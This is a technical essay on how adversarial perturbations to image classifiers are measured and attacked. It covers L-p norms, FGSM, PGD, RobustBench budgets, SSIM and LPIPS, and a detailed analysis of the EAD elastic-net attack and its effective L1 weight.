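# The infinity norm as a limit on adversarial perturbations, and the elastic-net alternative

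## How the size of an image change is measured

An adversarial example is an input altered so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it, usually by a change that a person would overlook. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took photographs that AlexNet, then a leading image classifier, labelled correctly, and computed a faint pattern of pixel changes for each one. AlexNet labelled the altered photographs "ostrich", though a viewer could hardly tell them from the originals. Random noise causes far fewer errors. On handwritten digits, noise strong enough to make the digits barely readable still left a classifier right about half the time, while much fainter computed changes reduced its accuracy to zero.

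The perturbation, δ, is the altered image minus the original. It must be small, because an attacker who could change an image without limit could replace a cat with a dog, and the model would be right to change its answer. "Small" therefore needs a definition that a computer can check. The most common choice is the infinity norm, the largest change to any single pixel value. Some researchers object that this norm is a poor guide to how similar two images look. Some of them turned to the elastic-net penalty, a weighted sum of the total absolute change and the total squared change, which *EAD* (Chen, Sharma and colleagues, 2017) uses in an attack.

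### Images as lists of numbers

A classifier receives a picture as a list of numbers. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) represents a grey image of h by w pixels as a vector of hw numbers, each giving the brightness of one pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. A colour image has three numbers per pixel, one each for red, green and blue. Image files usually store whole numbers from 0 to 255, so researchers divide by 255, and a change of 8/255 means eight steps on the file's scale.

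Papers on this subject often use three image datasets. MNIST contains greyscale images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels, or 784 numbers. CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs of ten kinds of object, each 32 by 32 pixels, or 3,072 numbers. ImageNet contains larger colour photographs in a thousand classes.

The perturbation is a vector of the same length n, and there are four common ways to turn it into one number:

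$$\|\delta\|_0 = \#\{i : \delta_i \neq 0\}, \qquad \|\delta\|_1 = \sum_{i=1}^{n} |\delta_i|, \qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n} \delta_i^2}, \qquad \|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|$$

The L0 count is the number of coordinates that changed, regardless of how much. It is not strictly a norm, because doubling δ does not double it. For colour images, Carlini and Wagner count pixels instead, so a pixel counts once even if all three of its colour values change. The L1 norm is the sum of the sizes of the changes. The L2 norm is straight-line distance. It squares each change before adding, so one large change counts more than many small ones with the same total. The infinity norm, L∞, is the size of the largest change.

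These measures can rank image changes very differently. For example, a 784-pixel grey image could be altered by changing every pixel by 0.3, or by changing only 20 pixels by 0.9 each.

| Measure | Every pixel by 0.3 | 20 pixels by 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| L0 count | 784 | 20 |
| L1 | 235.2 | 18 |
| L2 | 8.4 | 4.02 |
| L∞ | 0.3 | 0.9 |

The change to every pixel is thirteen times as large as the 20-pixel change when measured by L1, about twice as large by L2, and a third as large by L∞. An attacker under an L∞ limit of 0.3 may shift every pixel by 0.3 but may not shift even one by 0.31. An L2 limit of 5 instead allows the 20-pixel change and rules out the change to every pixel.

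None of the four numbers in the table depends on where the changes fall or whether they make pixels brighter or darker. If all 784 pixels change by the same amount, the numbers are the same whether every pixel gets brighter, which makes the whole image paler, or a random half get brighter and the rest darker, which produces speckle. Twenty altered pixels also give the same numbers whether they are scattered across the image or sit together and close the top of a 4 so that it reads as a 9.

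### Why the limit fell on the largest change

The first measure used was the L2 norm. Szegedy and colleagues looked for the perturbation with the smallest L2 norm that would give the image a chosen wrong label while keeping every pixel between 0 and 1. A year later, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued for L∞ in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, based on the precision of digital images. An 8-bit image discards all information finer than 1/255 of the brightness range. Two scenes that differ by less than that at every pixel could produce the same file, so a sensible classifier should not treat them differently. This condition limits the largest change at any pixel, which is what L∞ measures.

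The second half of their argument explains why models break this reasonable rule. Consider a linear model, which multiplies each input number by a weight and adds up the results. A perturbation changes its output by

$$w^\top(x+\delta) - w^\top x = w^\top \delta .$$

If no coordinate may move by more than ε, the most damaging change moves every coordinate by exactly ε in the direction of its weight's sign. This shifts the output by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, which is εmn when the n weights have an average absolute value of m. The shift therefore grows in proportion to n, even though the peak change stays at ε. With m = 0.1 and a peak change of 1/255, the output moves by about 0.3 for a 784-pixel image and by about 59 for a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, which has 150,528 coordinates.

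The same algebra shows why perturbations look so different under different limits. Under an L2 limit, the attacker does best by changing each pixel in proportion to its weight. Under an L1 limit, the attacker does best by changing only the pixel with the largest weight until it reaches black or white, then moving to the pixel with the next largest. This favours strong changes to a few pixels, whereas an L∞ limit favours faint changes across the whole image.

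Neural networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues guessed that they are close enough to it for the linear recipe to work. Their fast gradient sign method replaces the weights with the gradient of the loss. The loss J is a number that rises as the model's answer gets worse, and its gradient gives, for each pixel, the direction that raises it. One gradient calculation and one step produce the attack:

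$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big),$$

where θ stands for the model's parameters and y for the correct label. On MNIST with ε = 0.25, a simple linear classifier got 99.9% of the altered digits wrong, and a stronger network 89.4%.

The limit of 0.25 is hard to justify by sensor precision, because it is about 64 steps on the 0-to-255 scale and no sensor would discard a change that large. The precision argument does fit the paper's ImageNet example, where the largest pixel change matched the smallest bit of an 8-bit image. For MNIST, a footnote gives a separate reason. The pixels are essentially "ink" or "no ink", so a classifier ought to tolerate perturbations within a range of width 0.5, and people can read such digits without difficulty. This standard requires only that a person still read the image correctly, whereas the precision argument requires that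 the image be indistinguishable from the original. Both kinds of image count as "similar" in some sense, and researchers have used the L∞ limit as shorthand for both since 2014.

### Projected gradient descent and the usual budgets

What made L∞ the default was a method of defence. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, framed robust training as a contest between two optimisations:

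$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

The inner maximum is the attack, which looks for the worst perturbation within the budget ε. The outer minimum is the training, which adjusts the model until even that perturbation does little harm. Training a model this way, on adversarial examples generated during training, is called adversarial training.

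For the inner problem they used projected gradient descent, or PGD, which repeats the sign step in small increments:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y))\big).$$

The attack starts from a random point within ε of the original image. At each step it moves every pixel by α in the direction that raises the loss, and then the projection Π moves any pixel more than ε from its original value back to that limit. Mądry and colleagues found that a single step was not enough for training at large ε, because networks trained on one-step examples overfitted to them and showed no robustness against PGD.

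L∞ is also the easiest limit to work with, because the projection clips each pixel separately. Under an L1 limit, how much one pixel can change depends on how much all the others have changed, so the projection takes more work. Mądry and colleagues say they stepped along the sign of the gradient because it made the step size simpler to choose.

"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" set ε at 0.3 for MNIST and trained against a 40-step attack with a step size of 0.01. An ordinary network scored 99.2% on clean digits but 6.4% under a one-step attack. The adversarially trained network scored 98.8% on clean digits and 89.3% under the paper's strongest direct attack, 100 steps of PGD with 20 restarts. For CIFAR-10, the paper set ε at 8 on the 0-to-255 scale (8/255), and the adversarially trained network scored 87.3% on clean images and 45.8% under a 20-step attack. The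 paper says the set of allowed perturbations should capture "perceptual similarity between images" and names better notions of it as a direction for research, though whether the L∞ limit should be read as a model of perception is disputed. It also notes that an attacker who can change each pixel by more than 0.5, compared with the 0.3 allowed for MNIST, can turn any image into a uniform grey square, which no classifier can label.

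Both numbers then became conventional. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) observed in *RobustBench* that researchers habitually tested new attacks on the models that Mądry's group had released. Their public leaderboard of robust classifiers, also called RobustBench, set L∞ budgets of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and the hundred-class CIFAR-100, and 4/255 for ImageNet. They took these thresholds from earlier work, on the understanding that no perturbation within them should change an image's true label. A separate L2 track for CIFAR-10 has a budget of 0.5. A perturbation that uses the full 8/255 on all 3,072 coordinates has an L2 norm of 1.74, well over three times that budget, so the two tracks test quite different amounts of change.

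The conventions still held in 2026. In October, Asante, Tetteh and colleagues (2026), in *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection*, used 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a reduced version of ImageNet, and described this as "established practice". Their step size and step count for training on MNIST also match those of 2017. Within these limits, a 50-step attack reduced the accuracy of ordinarily trained models to 0.29% on MNIST and 0% on CIFAR-10. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) also uses 8/255 by default, and *VanillaBench* (2026), which compares robust models with ordinary ones, keeps the RobustBench limits, including the tighter 4/255 for ImageNet. So 8/255 is standard for small colour images, but not for colour images in general.

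In *RAID*, Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues (2025) attacked detectors of AI-generated pictures at 8/255 and at the larger limits of 16/255 and 32/255. By contrast, *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that 8/255 is already unrealistically strong on CIFAR-10. Its evidence is that simple detection algorithms could pick out the altered images almost perfectly, which doesn't show whether a person would notice the changes.

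### Fixed budgets and minimum distortion

The fast gradient sign method and PGD are fixed-budget attacks. The researcher chooses ε beforehand, and the attack does as much harm as it can inside that limit:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y).$$

The result is a rate, the share of images that the model gets wrong at that ε (or its complement, robust accuracy, the share it still gets right). A minimum-distortion attack turns the problem around and looks for the smallest perturbation that causes an error:

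$$\min_{\delta} \|\delta\|_p \quad \text{subject to the model misclassifying } x+\delta .$$

This form of the problem gives a distance for each image. Szegedy and colleagues used it, as did Carlini and Wagner, who built separate attacks for L0, L2 and L∞. "The C&W attack" usually means the L2 version. The problem is too hard to solve exactly for a neural network, so in practice these attacks minimise a weighted sum of the size of δ and a penalty for failing to fool the model, and search for the weighting that gives the smallest successful change. Some of the changes they found were tiny, and in one extreme ImageNet case, altering only the lowest-order bit of each pixel was enough to fool the model.

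Distances carry more information than a rate at one budget. Once an attack has found a distance d(x) for every image x in a test set D, the robust accuracy at any budget follows by counting:

$$\rho(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} \mathbb{1}\,[\,d(x) > \varepsilon\,].$$

Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, argue on this ground that testing at a single ε is a mistake. The curves of two models can cross, so one can look more robust at a small budget and the other at a larger one. When they varied the budget on ImageNet, all ten models moved by at least two places in the L∞ ranking. A weak attack distorts the curve, though, because it returns distances that are too long and makes the model look more robust than it is.

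Training at one fixed budget can leave a network more vulnerable to smaller changes than to larger ones. In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) examined a network after one-step adversarial training at 8/255 had gone wrong. Its accuracy under the one-step attack stayed high at 6/255 but dropped sharply at 2/255. The network was robust to particular sizes of perturbation, not to everything within the limit. Some researchers now report results over a range of budgets. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) gives accuracy under PGD on MNIST at every budget from 0 to 0.4 in steps of 0.01, along with the mean L2 distortion of the C&W attack.

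The one-step sign attack changes practically every pixel by the full ε, even when a smaller change would have worked. Carlini and Wagner stress that its designers wanted speed and did not intend it to find minimal perturbations. The C&W attack searches for the smallest change that works. Its images therefore tend to look cleaner than the sign attack's, but some of that advantage comes from the search and would remain whatever norm the attack used.

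### SSIM and LPIPS

Two other measures come up often in this debate, both of them attempts to follow human judgement more closely than pixel arithmetic does. The structural similarity index, SSIM, compares two images through small windows at matching positions. For windows a and b with mean brightness μ, variance σ² and covariance σ_ab, it is

$$\mathrm{SSIM}(a,b) = \frac{(2\mu_a\mu_b + c_1)(2\sigma_{ab} + c_2)}{(\mu_a^2+\mu_b^2+c_1)(\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2+c_2)},$$

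where c₁ and c₂ are small constants that prevent division by zero. The formula combines agreement in brightness, in contrast and in structure (whether the two windows get lighter and darker in the same places), and the score for the whole image is the average over windows. Scores run from −1 to 1, with 1 for identical images. Unlike the norms, SSIM does depend on where a change falls: the same speckle costs more on a flat background than on a busy texture.

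LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) compares two images by passing both through a neural network trained on a visual task. It is a weighted sum of the squared differences between the network's internal responses at several layers. The weights are fitted to people's judgements about which of two distorted patches looks closer to an original. A lower value means the images are more similar.

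Using a network's internal responses to measure the size of an image change is awkward, as Goodfellow and colleagues had noticed by 2014. Computer-vision researchers were already using the distance between such responses to approximate perceptual distance. Adversarial examples are pairs of images that look the same to a person but produce very different responses in a network, so this approximation is least trustworthy for them.

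### Necessity and sufficiency

Any of these measures can serve as a limit by accepting an altered image x′ if D(x, x′) ≤ ε, where D is the chosen distance and ε is a threshold. In *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) distinguished two properties of such a limit. It is *necessary* for similarity if every image that looks similar to the original satisfies it, and *sufficient* if every image that satisfies it looks similar to the original.

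The two conditions can fail independently, with different consequences. If a limit is not necessary, attackers who stay within it miss some convincing adversarial images, and a model trained only on perturbations inside the limit remains vulnerable to those outside it. If the limit is not sufficient, an attack may count as a success even though any viewer would see that the picture had changed. Training can then also teach the model to keep its original answer on images that people would classify differently.

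Necessity is the easier of the two to refute, because it takes only one counterexample. Sharif and colleagues point to CIFAR-10-sized pictures of a dog and a horse that other researchers had rotated and shifted slightly. The dog still looks like the same dog, yet at least 3,010 of the 3,072 coordinates changed, the L2 distance is at least 15.83, and the L∞ distance is at least 0.87 out of a possible 1. Whether the pictures count as "similar" is debatable, since a viewer comparing them side by side would notice the shift. But the viewer would still recognize the same animal, and the digits that Goodfellow and colleagues altered by 0.25 were at least as easy to tell from their originals.

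No value of ε makes an L∞ limit both a necessary and a sufficient condition. Admitting the rotated dog requires an ε of at least 0.87, but any ε above 0.5 also admits the uniform grey square. At the budgets in use, 0.3 and 8/255, the limit is not a necessary condition. Whether it is sufficient at those budgets depends on what people see in the images within them.

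## The elastic-net attack and what it minimises

Unlike PGD, EAD has no fixed budget. In the attack that Chen and colleagues designed, any pixel may change by any amount between black and white, but every change adds to a penalty. Given an original image x₀ and a wrong label t that the attacker has picked, EAD sets out to solve

$$\min_{x}\; c\,f(x,t) + \beta\|x-x_0\|_1 + \|x-x_0\|_2^2 \quad \text{subject to } x \in [0,1]^n .$$

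The function f measures how far the model is from outputting t, and c sets the weight of f. The remaining two terms are the elastic-net penalty, with β as the weight of the L1 part. The condition on x keeps every pixel within the range of a real image. The objective has no term for the peak change. If β is 0, the L1 term disappears and the problem becomes that of the C&W attack, so Chen and colleagues could study the effect of the L1 term by varying only β.

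The elastic-net penalty comes from regression. Statisticians fitting a model with thousands of candidate variables often penalise large coefficients to stop the model from fitting noise. The lasso penalises the sum of the absolute coefficients and sets many of them to exactly zero. Ridge regression penalises the sum of their squares, which shrinks all the coefficients but rarely removes any. Zou and Hastie combined the two in 2005 as the elastic net, which can keep a group of highly correlated variables where the lasso tends to keep one and drop the rest. EAD treats the pixels as the variables and the changes to them as the coefficients. Chen and colleagues wanted the L1 part mainly because it is an easily optimised substitute for the L0 count, and because nobody had explored L1 attacks rigorously.

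Changing a pixel by d adds βd + d² to the penalty, so the penalty grows at a rate of β + 2d. With the squared part alone, this rate is near zero for small changes, and the best perturbation spreads faint changes over every pixel where a change lowers c·f. The L1 part adds β per unit from the start, so a pixel keeps its original value unless changing it lowers c·f by more than β per unit of change.

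### The margin loss, κ and the search for c

Chen and colleagues took f from the C&W attack. It uses the network's logits, the raw scores for each class before the network converts them to probabilities:

$$f(x,t) = \max\Big\{\max_{j\neq t} Z_j(x) - Z_t(x),\; -\kappa\Big\},$$

where Z_j is the logit of class j and κ ≥ 0 is the confidence parameter. Suppose that a network gives a handwritten digit a score of 8 for "4", 5 for "9" and less for everything else, and that the attacker wants "9". Then f is 3. As the attack changes the image, the gap closes. With κ = 0, f reaches zero when the scores draw level and stays there, so only the penalty still acts, pulling the image back towards the original. The finished image ends up barely on the wrong side of the decision. With κ = 20, f keeps falling until "9" leads by 20.

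A larger κ helps when the attacker builds an image on one network and uses it against another. Chen and colleagues tested this on MNIST against a network they had trained by defensive distillation, a defence that retrains a network on the class probabilities from an earlier one. Carlini and Wagner had already broken that defence with direct attacks. At κ = 0, images built on an ordinary network with either EAD or the C&W attack fooled the distilled network only about 1% of the time. EAD's success rate peaked at 98.6%, at κ = 50, and the C&W attack's at 87.4%, at κ = 40. At κ = 40, EAD transferred more often than the C&W attack (95.2% against 87.4%) and with a smaller average L1 distance (52.3 against 61.3).

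EAD's successful images at κ = 50 had large perturbations, with an average L1 distance of 66.2 and an average peak change of 0.978, so at least one pixel typically changed almost completely from black to white or the reverse. A direct EAD attack on the ordinary network, at κ = 0, needed an L1 distance of only 17.4. EAD results about transfer and EAD results about minimal distortion come from different images.

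Like other minimum-distortion attacks, EAD has to search for the weighting, here c, that gives the smallest successful change. A larger c makes success more likely but allows a bigger perturbation. The search takes nine rounds, starting at c = 0.001 and multiplying c by ten after each failure. Once a value works, each later round tries the midpoint between the largest value that failed and the smallest that succeeded. If c = 1 is the first success, for example, the remaining five rounds search between 0.1 and 1. Each round runs for 1,000 iterations, so each image requires 9,000 gradient calculations. To reduce computation, Chen and colleagues suggest in the instructions for their code running a single round with a large fixed c, but this gives up the search for the smallest c that works.

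### One iteration, step by step

Ordinary gradient descent works poorly on the L1 term, which has a corner at zero change. Its steps tend to jump back and forth across the corner without landing on it, so the perturbation never becomes sparse. Chen and colleagues therefore used the iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm, which handles the smooth part of the objective, g(x) = c·f(x,t) + ‖x − x₀‖₂², separately from the L1 term.

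Each iteration begins with a gradient step on g alone. From the current point y, the attack moves to z = y − α∇g(y), where α is the step size. It then compares each pixel of z with the original and applies the shrinkage-thresholding rule:

$$[S_\beta(z)]_i = \begin{cases} \min\{z_i - \beta,\, 1\} & \text{if } z_i - x_{0i} > \beta,\\ x_{0i} & \text{if } |z_i - x_{0i}| \le \beta,\\ \max\{z_i + \beta,\, 0\} & \text{if } z_i - x_{0i} < -\beta. \end{cases}$$

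With β = 0.01, three pixels might fare as follows.

| Original value | After the gradient step | Change so far | After thresholding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.500 | 0.530 | +0.030 | 0.520 |
| 0.500 | 0.494 | −0.006 | 0.500 |
| 0.990 | 1.025 | +0.035 | 1.000 |

The rule reduces the change in the pixel at 0.530 by 0.01. The pixel at 0.494 has changed by less than 0.01, so the rule returns it to exactly its original value. The bright pixel drops to 1.015, which is still above the maximum pixel value, so the rule clips it to 1.

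A momentum step follows. The next gradient step starts a little beyond the new image, in the direction of the latest move:

$$y^{(k+1)} = x^{(k+1)} + \frac{k}{k+3}\big(x^{(k+1)} - x^{(k)}\big).$$

The fraction is 0 at the first iteration, 1/4 at the second, and close to 1 by the end of the run. The step size starts at 0.01 and decays on a square-root schedule.

Many of the intermediate images in a run already fool the model. Chen and colleagues used two rules for choosing among them. The elastic-net rule takes the successful image with the smallest β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂², and the L1 rule takes the one with the smallest ‖δ‖₁.

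### The L1 weight that the update applies

The update above does not solve the objective that Chen and colleagues wrote down. To minimise a smooth function g plus a penalty λ‖x − x₀‖₁, the standard method, proximal gradient descent, takes the gradient step to z and then finds the point

$$\arg\min_{u}\; \frac{1}{2\alpha}\|u - z\|_2^2 + \lambda\|u-x_0\|_1 \;=\; \arg\min_{u}\; \frac{1}{2}\|u - z\|_2^2 + \alpha\lambda\|u-x_0\|_1 .$$

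Each pixel can be solved on its own, and the solution shrinks its change by αλ, the step size times the penalty weight. EAD shrinks it by β. Setting αλ = β gives an effective L1 weight of

$$\lambda = \frac{\beta}{\alpha}.$$

The same answer comes from looking at where the update stops moving. Take a pixel that has settled at a value above its original and below 1. One more iteration leaves it in place only if

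$$x_i = x_i - \alpha\,\partial_i g(x) - \beta, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \partial_i g(x) = -\frac{\beta}{\alpha},$$

whereas the stated objective has its minimum where the derivative is −β. Momentum makes no difference here, because it vanishes once the image stops changing.

With β = 0.001 and the initial step size of 0.01, the effective L1 weight is 0.1, a hundred times the stated value. It then rises as the steps get shorter, so no single elastic-net objective describes the whole run. If the step size follows 0.01 × √(1 − k/1000), the weight reaches 0.14 halfway through the run, 0.32 after 900 iterations and about 3.2 on the last iteration.

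The supplementary proof has the same gap. Chen and colleagues define their thresholding step as the minimiser of ½‖u − z‖₂² + β‖u − x₀‖₁ over images in [0,1], and S_β, including its clipping, solves that problem exactly. But they apply it after a gradient step of size α without multiplying β by α, so the argument holds only when α = 1. Later implementations follow the published rule. Araujo's version for the AdverTorch library (2019, *advertorch / attacks / ead.py*) thresholds at a fixed β while the step size decays by the formula above, as does the version in torchattacks, another attack library. Both are third-party ports, so we can't tell from them which code produced the 2017 numbers.

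The factor of a hundred makes a practical difference. At β = 0.001, the L1 penalty for changing a pixel exceeds the squared penalty only for changes below 0.001, a quarter of one step on the 0-to-255 scale. At β = 0.1, the L1 penalty is larger for changes up to 25 steps. Solving the stated objective exactly at β = 0.001 would therefore give an image close to a C&W image.

The elastic-net selection rule does use the stated β, but for a typical MNIST image at β = 0.001, the L1 term adds only about 0.017 to a score of about 4.0, less than half a percent. The updates have already made the candidate perturbations sparse, and the rule in effect picks the candidate with the smallest L2 distance from the original image.

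### What raising β does

Chen and colleagues tested EAD on 1,000 correctly classified test images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, using networks based on Carlini and Wagner's. For ImageNet, they attacked Inception-v3, a standard classifier, with 100 images and nine wrong labels. All the attacks were targeted, meaning that each aimed for a specific wrong label. In the "average case", that label is chosen at random for each image. In the "best case", it is the label that requires the least distortion, and in the "worst case", the one that requires the most.

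Another way to try to minimise the elastic-net objective is the C&W attack's own technique, which writes each pixel as (1 + tanh w)/2, so that it always lies between 0 and 1, and then adjusts w with a general-purpose optimiser. The table compares this technique on MNIST with EAD using the elastic-net rule. It gives average-case distances, all at a 100% success rate.

| β | L1, tanh technique | L1, EAD | L2, EAD | L∞, EAD |
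|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22.46 | 22.63 | 1.953 | 0.512 |
| 0.00001 | 22.66 | 22.60 | 1.980 | 0.515 |
| 0.0001 | 23.11 | 20.98 | 1.951 | 0.521 |
| 0.001 | 22.42 | 17.40 | 2.001 | 0.594 |
| 0.01 | 22.27 | 13.56 | 2.395 | 0.852 |

Raising β from 0 to 0.01 cuts EAD's L1 distance by 40% and raises its L∞ distance by two thirds, but it barely changes the tanh technique's results. Chen and colleagues attribute this difference to the inefficiency of gradient methods on functions with corners. The missing step size could also explain it, because the tanh technique applied the stated weight while EAD's updates applied at least a hundred times as much. If it does, the tanh results at β = 0.01 should resemble EAD's at 0.0001, and in several places they do. In the best case on MNIST, the L1, L2 and L∞ distances are 12.98, 1.380 and 0.389 for the tanh technique at 0.01, and 12.79, 1.372 and 0.388 for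 EAD at 0.0001. In the average case on CIFAR-10, they are 11.51, 0.408 and 0.055 for the tanh technique, and 10.40, 0.414 and 0.058 for EAD. The match is looser elsewhere (22.27 for the tanh technique and 20.98 for EAD for the average L1 distance on MNIST), so the corners may well account for part of the gap.

The peak rises as the total falls because the L1 penalty concentrates the change in the pixels that raise the target's score most per unit. Suppose the attack must raise that score by 1.4, and three pixels raise it by 3, 2 and 1 per unit of change. With only a squared penalty, the best changes are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, giving an L1 distance of 0.6 and a peak of 0.3. Adding an L1 penalty with a weight of 0.35 makes the weakest pixel not worth changing. The other two then change by 0.35 and 0.175, so the L1 distance falls to 0.525 while the peak rises to 0.35. At a weight of about 1.87, only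 the strongest pixel changes, and the L1 distance and peak are both 0.467.

For any perturbation, the three norms are also tied together by

$$\|\delta\|_\infty \;\ge\; \frac{\|\delta\|_2^2}{\|\delta\|_1},$$

because no squared change can exceed the peak times that change. If the L1 distance falls while the L2 distance holds steady or grows, this lower bound on the peak goes up. Using the MNIST averages, it rises from about 0.17 at β = 0 to 0.42 at β = 0.01.

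Increasing β, the weight on the L1 term, can increase L1 distortion. On CIFAR-10 with the L1 rule, the average L1 distance was 5.15 at β = 0.005 and 6.57 at β = 0.05. Chen and colleagues attribute this to excessive shrinking and thresholding. At β = 0.05, every iteration cancels any change smaller than about 13 steps on the 0-to-255 scale, including many that would have helped the attack.

### Comparison with the C&W attack and the L∞ attack

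To compare attacks, Chen and colleagues fixed β at 0.001. Their L∞ attack was the iterative fast gradient method, which takes ten sign steps and clips the result to the budget. They ran it at up to 1,000 budgets per image and kept the smallest that worked, so this was also a search for a minimal perturbation. It used slightly more gradient calculations than EAD. The attacks in all four rows below had a 100% success rate, and the cells give average L1, L2 and L∞ distances.

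| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| C&W | 22.46 / 1.972 / 0.514 | 13.62 / 0.392 / 0.044 | 232.2 / 0.705 / 0.030 |
| Iterative L∞ | 71.39 / 3.472 / 0.227 | 33.30 / 0.680 / 0.018 | 864.2 / 2.079 / 0.010 |
| EAD, elastic-net rule | 17.40 / 2.001 / 0.594 | 8.18 / 0.502 / 0.097 | 69.47 / 1.563 / 0.238 |
| EAD, L1 rule | 14.11 / 2.211 / 0.768 | 6.07 / 0.613 / 0.170 | 40.90 / 1.598 / 0.293 |

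As expected, each attack does best on the measure it minimises. On ImageNet, the iterative L∞ attack's peak change is only 0.01, under three steps on the 0-to-255 scale, but its total change is more than twelve times that of EAD with the elastic-net rule. EAD's average peak change is 0.238, or 61 steps, about fifteen times the 4/255 limit that RobustBench uses for ImageNet. An evaluation at that limit would exclude an image with a change that large.

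Chen and colleagues did not report how many pixels changed, but their L₁ and L₂ distances give a rough estimate. A perturbation must alter at least (‖δ‖₁/‖δ‖₂)² coordinates, with equality when all the changes are the same size. An Inception-v3 input has 268,203 coordinates. Applied to the ImageNet averages, the formula gives about 2,000 altered coordinates for EAD with the elastic-net rule, 108,000 for the C&W attack and 173,000 for the L∞ attack.

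EAD also beat an earlier L1 attack, a version of the iterative method that scales its gradient steps by the L1 norm. That attack always succeeded on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but EAD's L1 distances were 47% and 53% lower. On ImageNet, the earlier attack succeeded 77% of the time, and EAD's average L1 distance was 87% lower.

Chen and colleagues conclude that L2 and L∞ distances are "insufficient for evaluating the robustness of neural networks", because the L1 rule works every time despite large distances on both measures. The success rate alone doesn't support this conclusion. The networks had no defence and EAD had no limit on distortion, so 100% success was to be expected whatever the images looked like. The conclusion also depends on the premise that images with a large peak change can still look like the originals.

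### What the 2017 paper shows about appearance

Chen and colleagues describe the L1 distance as the "total variation" of the perturbation. In image processing, that term usually means the sum of the absolute differences between neighbouring pixels, which measures roughness. Brightening every pixel of a 784-pixel image by 0.1 gives an L1 distance of 78.4 and a total variation of zero. Changing one pixel in the middle by 0.9 gives an L1 distance of 0.9 and a total variation of 3.6, because the perturbation differs by 0.9 between that pixel and each of its four neighbours. EAD penalises the L1 distance but not roughness, so its sparse perturbations may be quite rough for their size.

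In the main text, Chen and colleagues call EAD's images "visually indistinguishable", along with those of the other attacks that always succeeded. Their evidence is pictures in the supplement: grids of MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 photographs for each attack, and a single ostrich for ImageNet. They did not ask viewers to compare the images, and they reported no perceptual measure. In the supplement, they make the claim only for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and say that the iterative attack's MNIST digits look blurrier than those of EAD and the C&W attack. Under the L1 rule, the largest pixel change in a digit averages 0.768, which is most of the way from black to white, so someone would probably notice it.

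According to the paper, EAD's images look as close to the originals as C&W images do. The stronger case against the infinity norm came a month later, when Sharma and Chen (2017) used EAD against Mądry's adversarially trained MNIST network.

### How close EAD comes to the smallest L1 distance

Since 2017, researchers have built attacks that find smaller L1 perturbations. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, compared 102 implementations of 20 attacks, 21 of them under the L1 norm on CIFAR-10, and gave each at most 2,000 passes through the model per image, counting forward and backward passes separately. They scored each attack against an imaginary best one, which takes the shortest distance that any attack found for each image. The score, called optimality, is

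$$\xi = \frac{\rho\,\varepsilon_0 - A}{\rho\,\varepsilon_0 - A^{*}},$$

where ρ is the model's accuracy on clean images, ε₀ is the budget at which the best attack fools the model on every image, and A and A* are the areas under the robust-accuracy curves of the tested attack and the best one, up to ε₀. Such an area equals the average distance at which the attack succeeds, if distances beyond ε₀ count as ε₀ and images that the model already gets wrong count as zero. An attack that always finds the shortest known distance scores 100%. A score of 80% does not mean that distances are 20% too long, because the shortfall is a share of ρε₀ − A*, which depends on the hardest image in the set.

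Cinà and colleagues tested EAD in two software libraries, FoolBox and ART. The table shows L1 optimality on their five CIFAR-10 models, in percent.

| CIFAR-10 model | Best single attack | EAD in FoolBox | EAD in ART |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 97 | 82 | 73 |
| Certified defence | 91 | 61 | 41 |
| Trained to resist unseen attacks | 94 | 48 | 57 |
| Defence that obscures gradients | 93 | 83 | 38 |
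| Adversarial training with extra data | 97 | 86 | 58 |

FoolBox's version of EAD averages 72% and ranks fifth among the L1 attacks. ART's version averages 53% and is listed among the five worst. The leading attack, a primal-dual method called PDPGD, averages 93.2%. On ImageNet, FoolBox's version comes closer to the leader, scoring 90.7% over four models against 98%. It again ranks fifth, but it took 78 seconds where the leader took 1,086.

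Some of the gap between the two versions comes from the limit on passes. ART's EAD uses about five backward passes for every forward one, and it reached the limit on every CIFAR-10 model. FoolBox's version stopped after roughly 610 passes on ImageNet, with more than two thirds of its allowance unused. The 2017 experiments ran far longer searches, with 9,000 gradient calculations per image, which would have needed some 18,000 passes. Cinà and colleagues kept each library's default settings and ran only untargeted attacks, which accept any wrong label. They did not test the code that Chen and colleagues released. EAD might score higher with a longer search, but how much higher is unknown.

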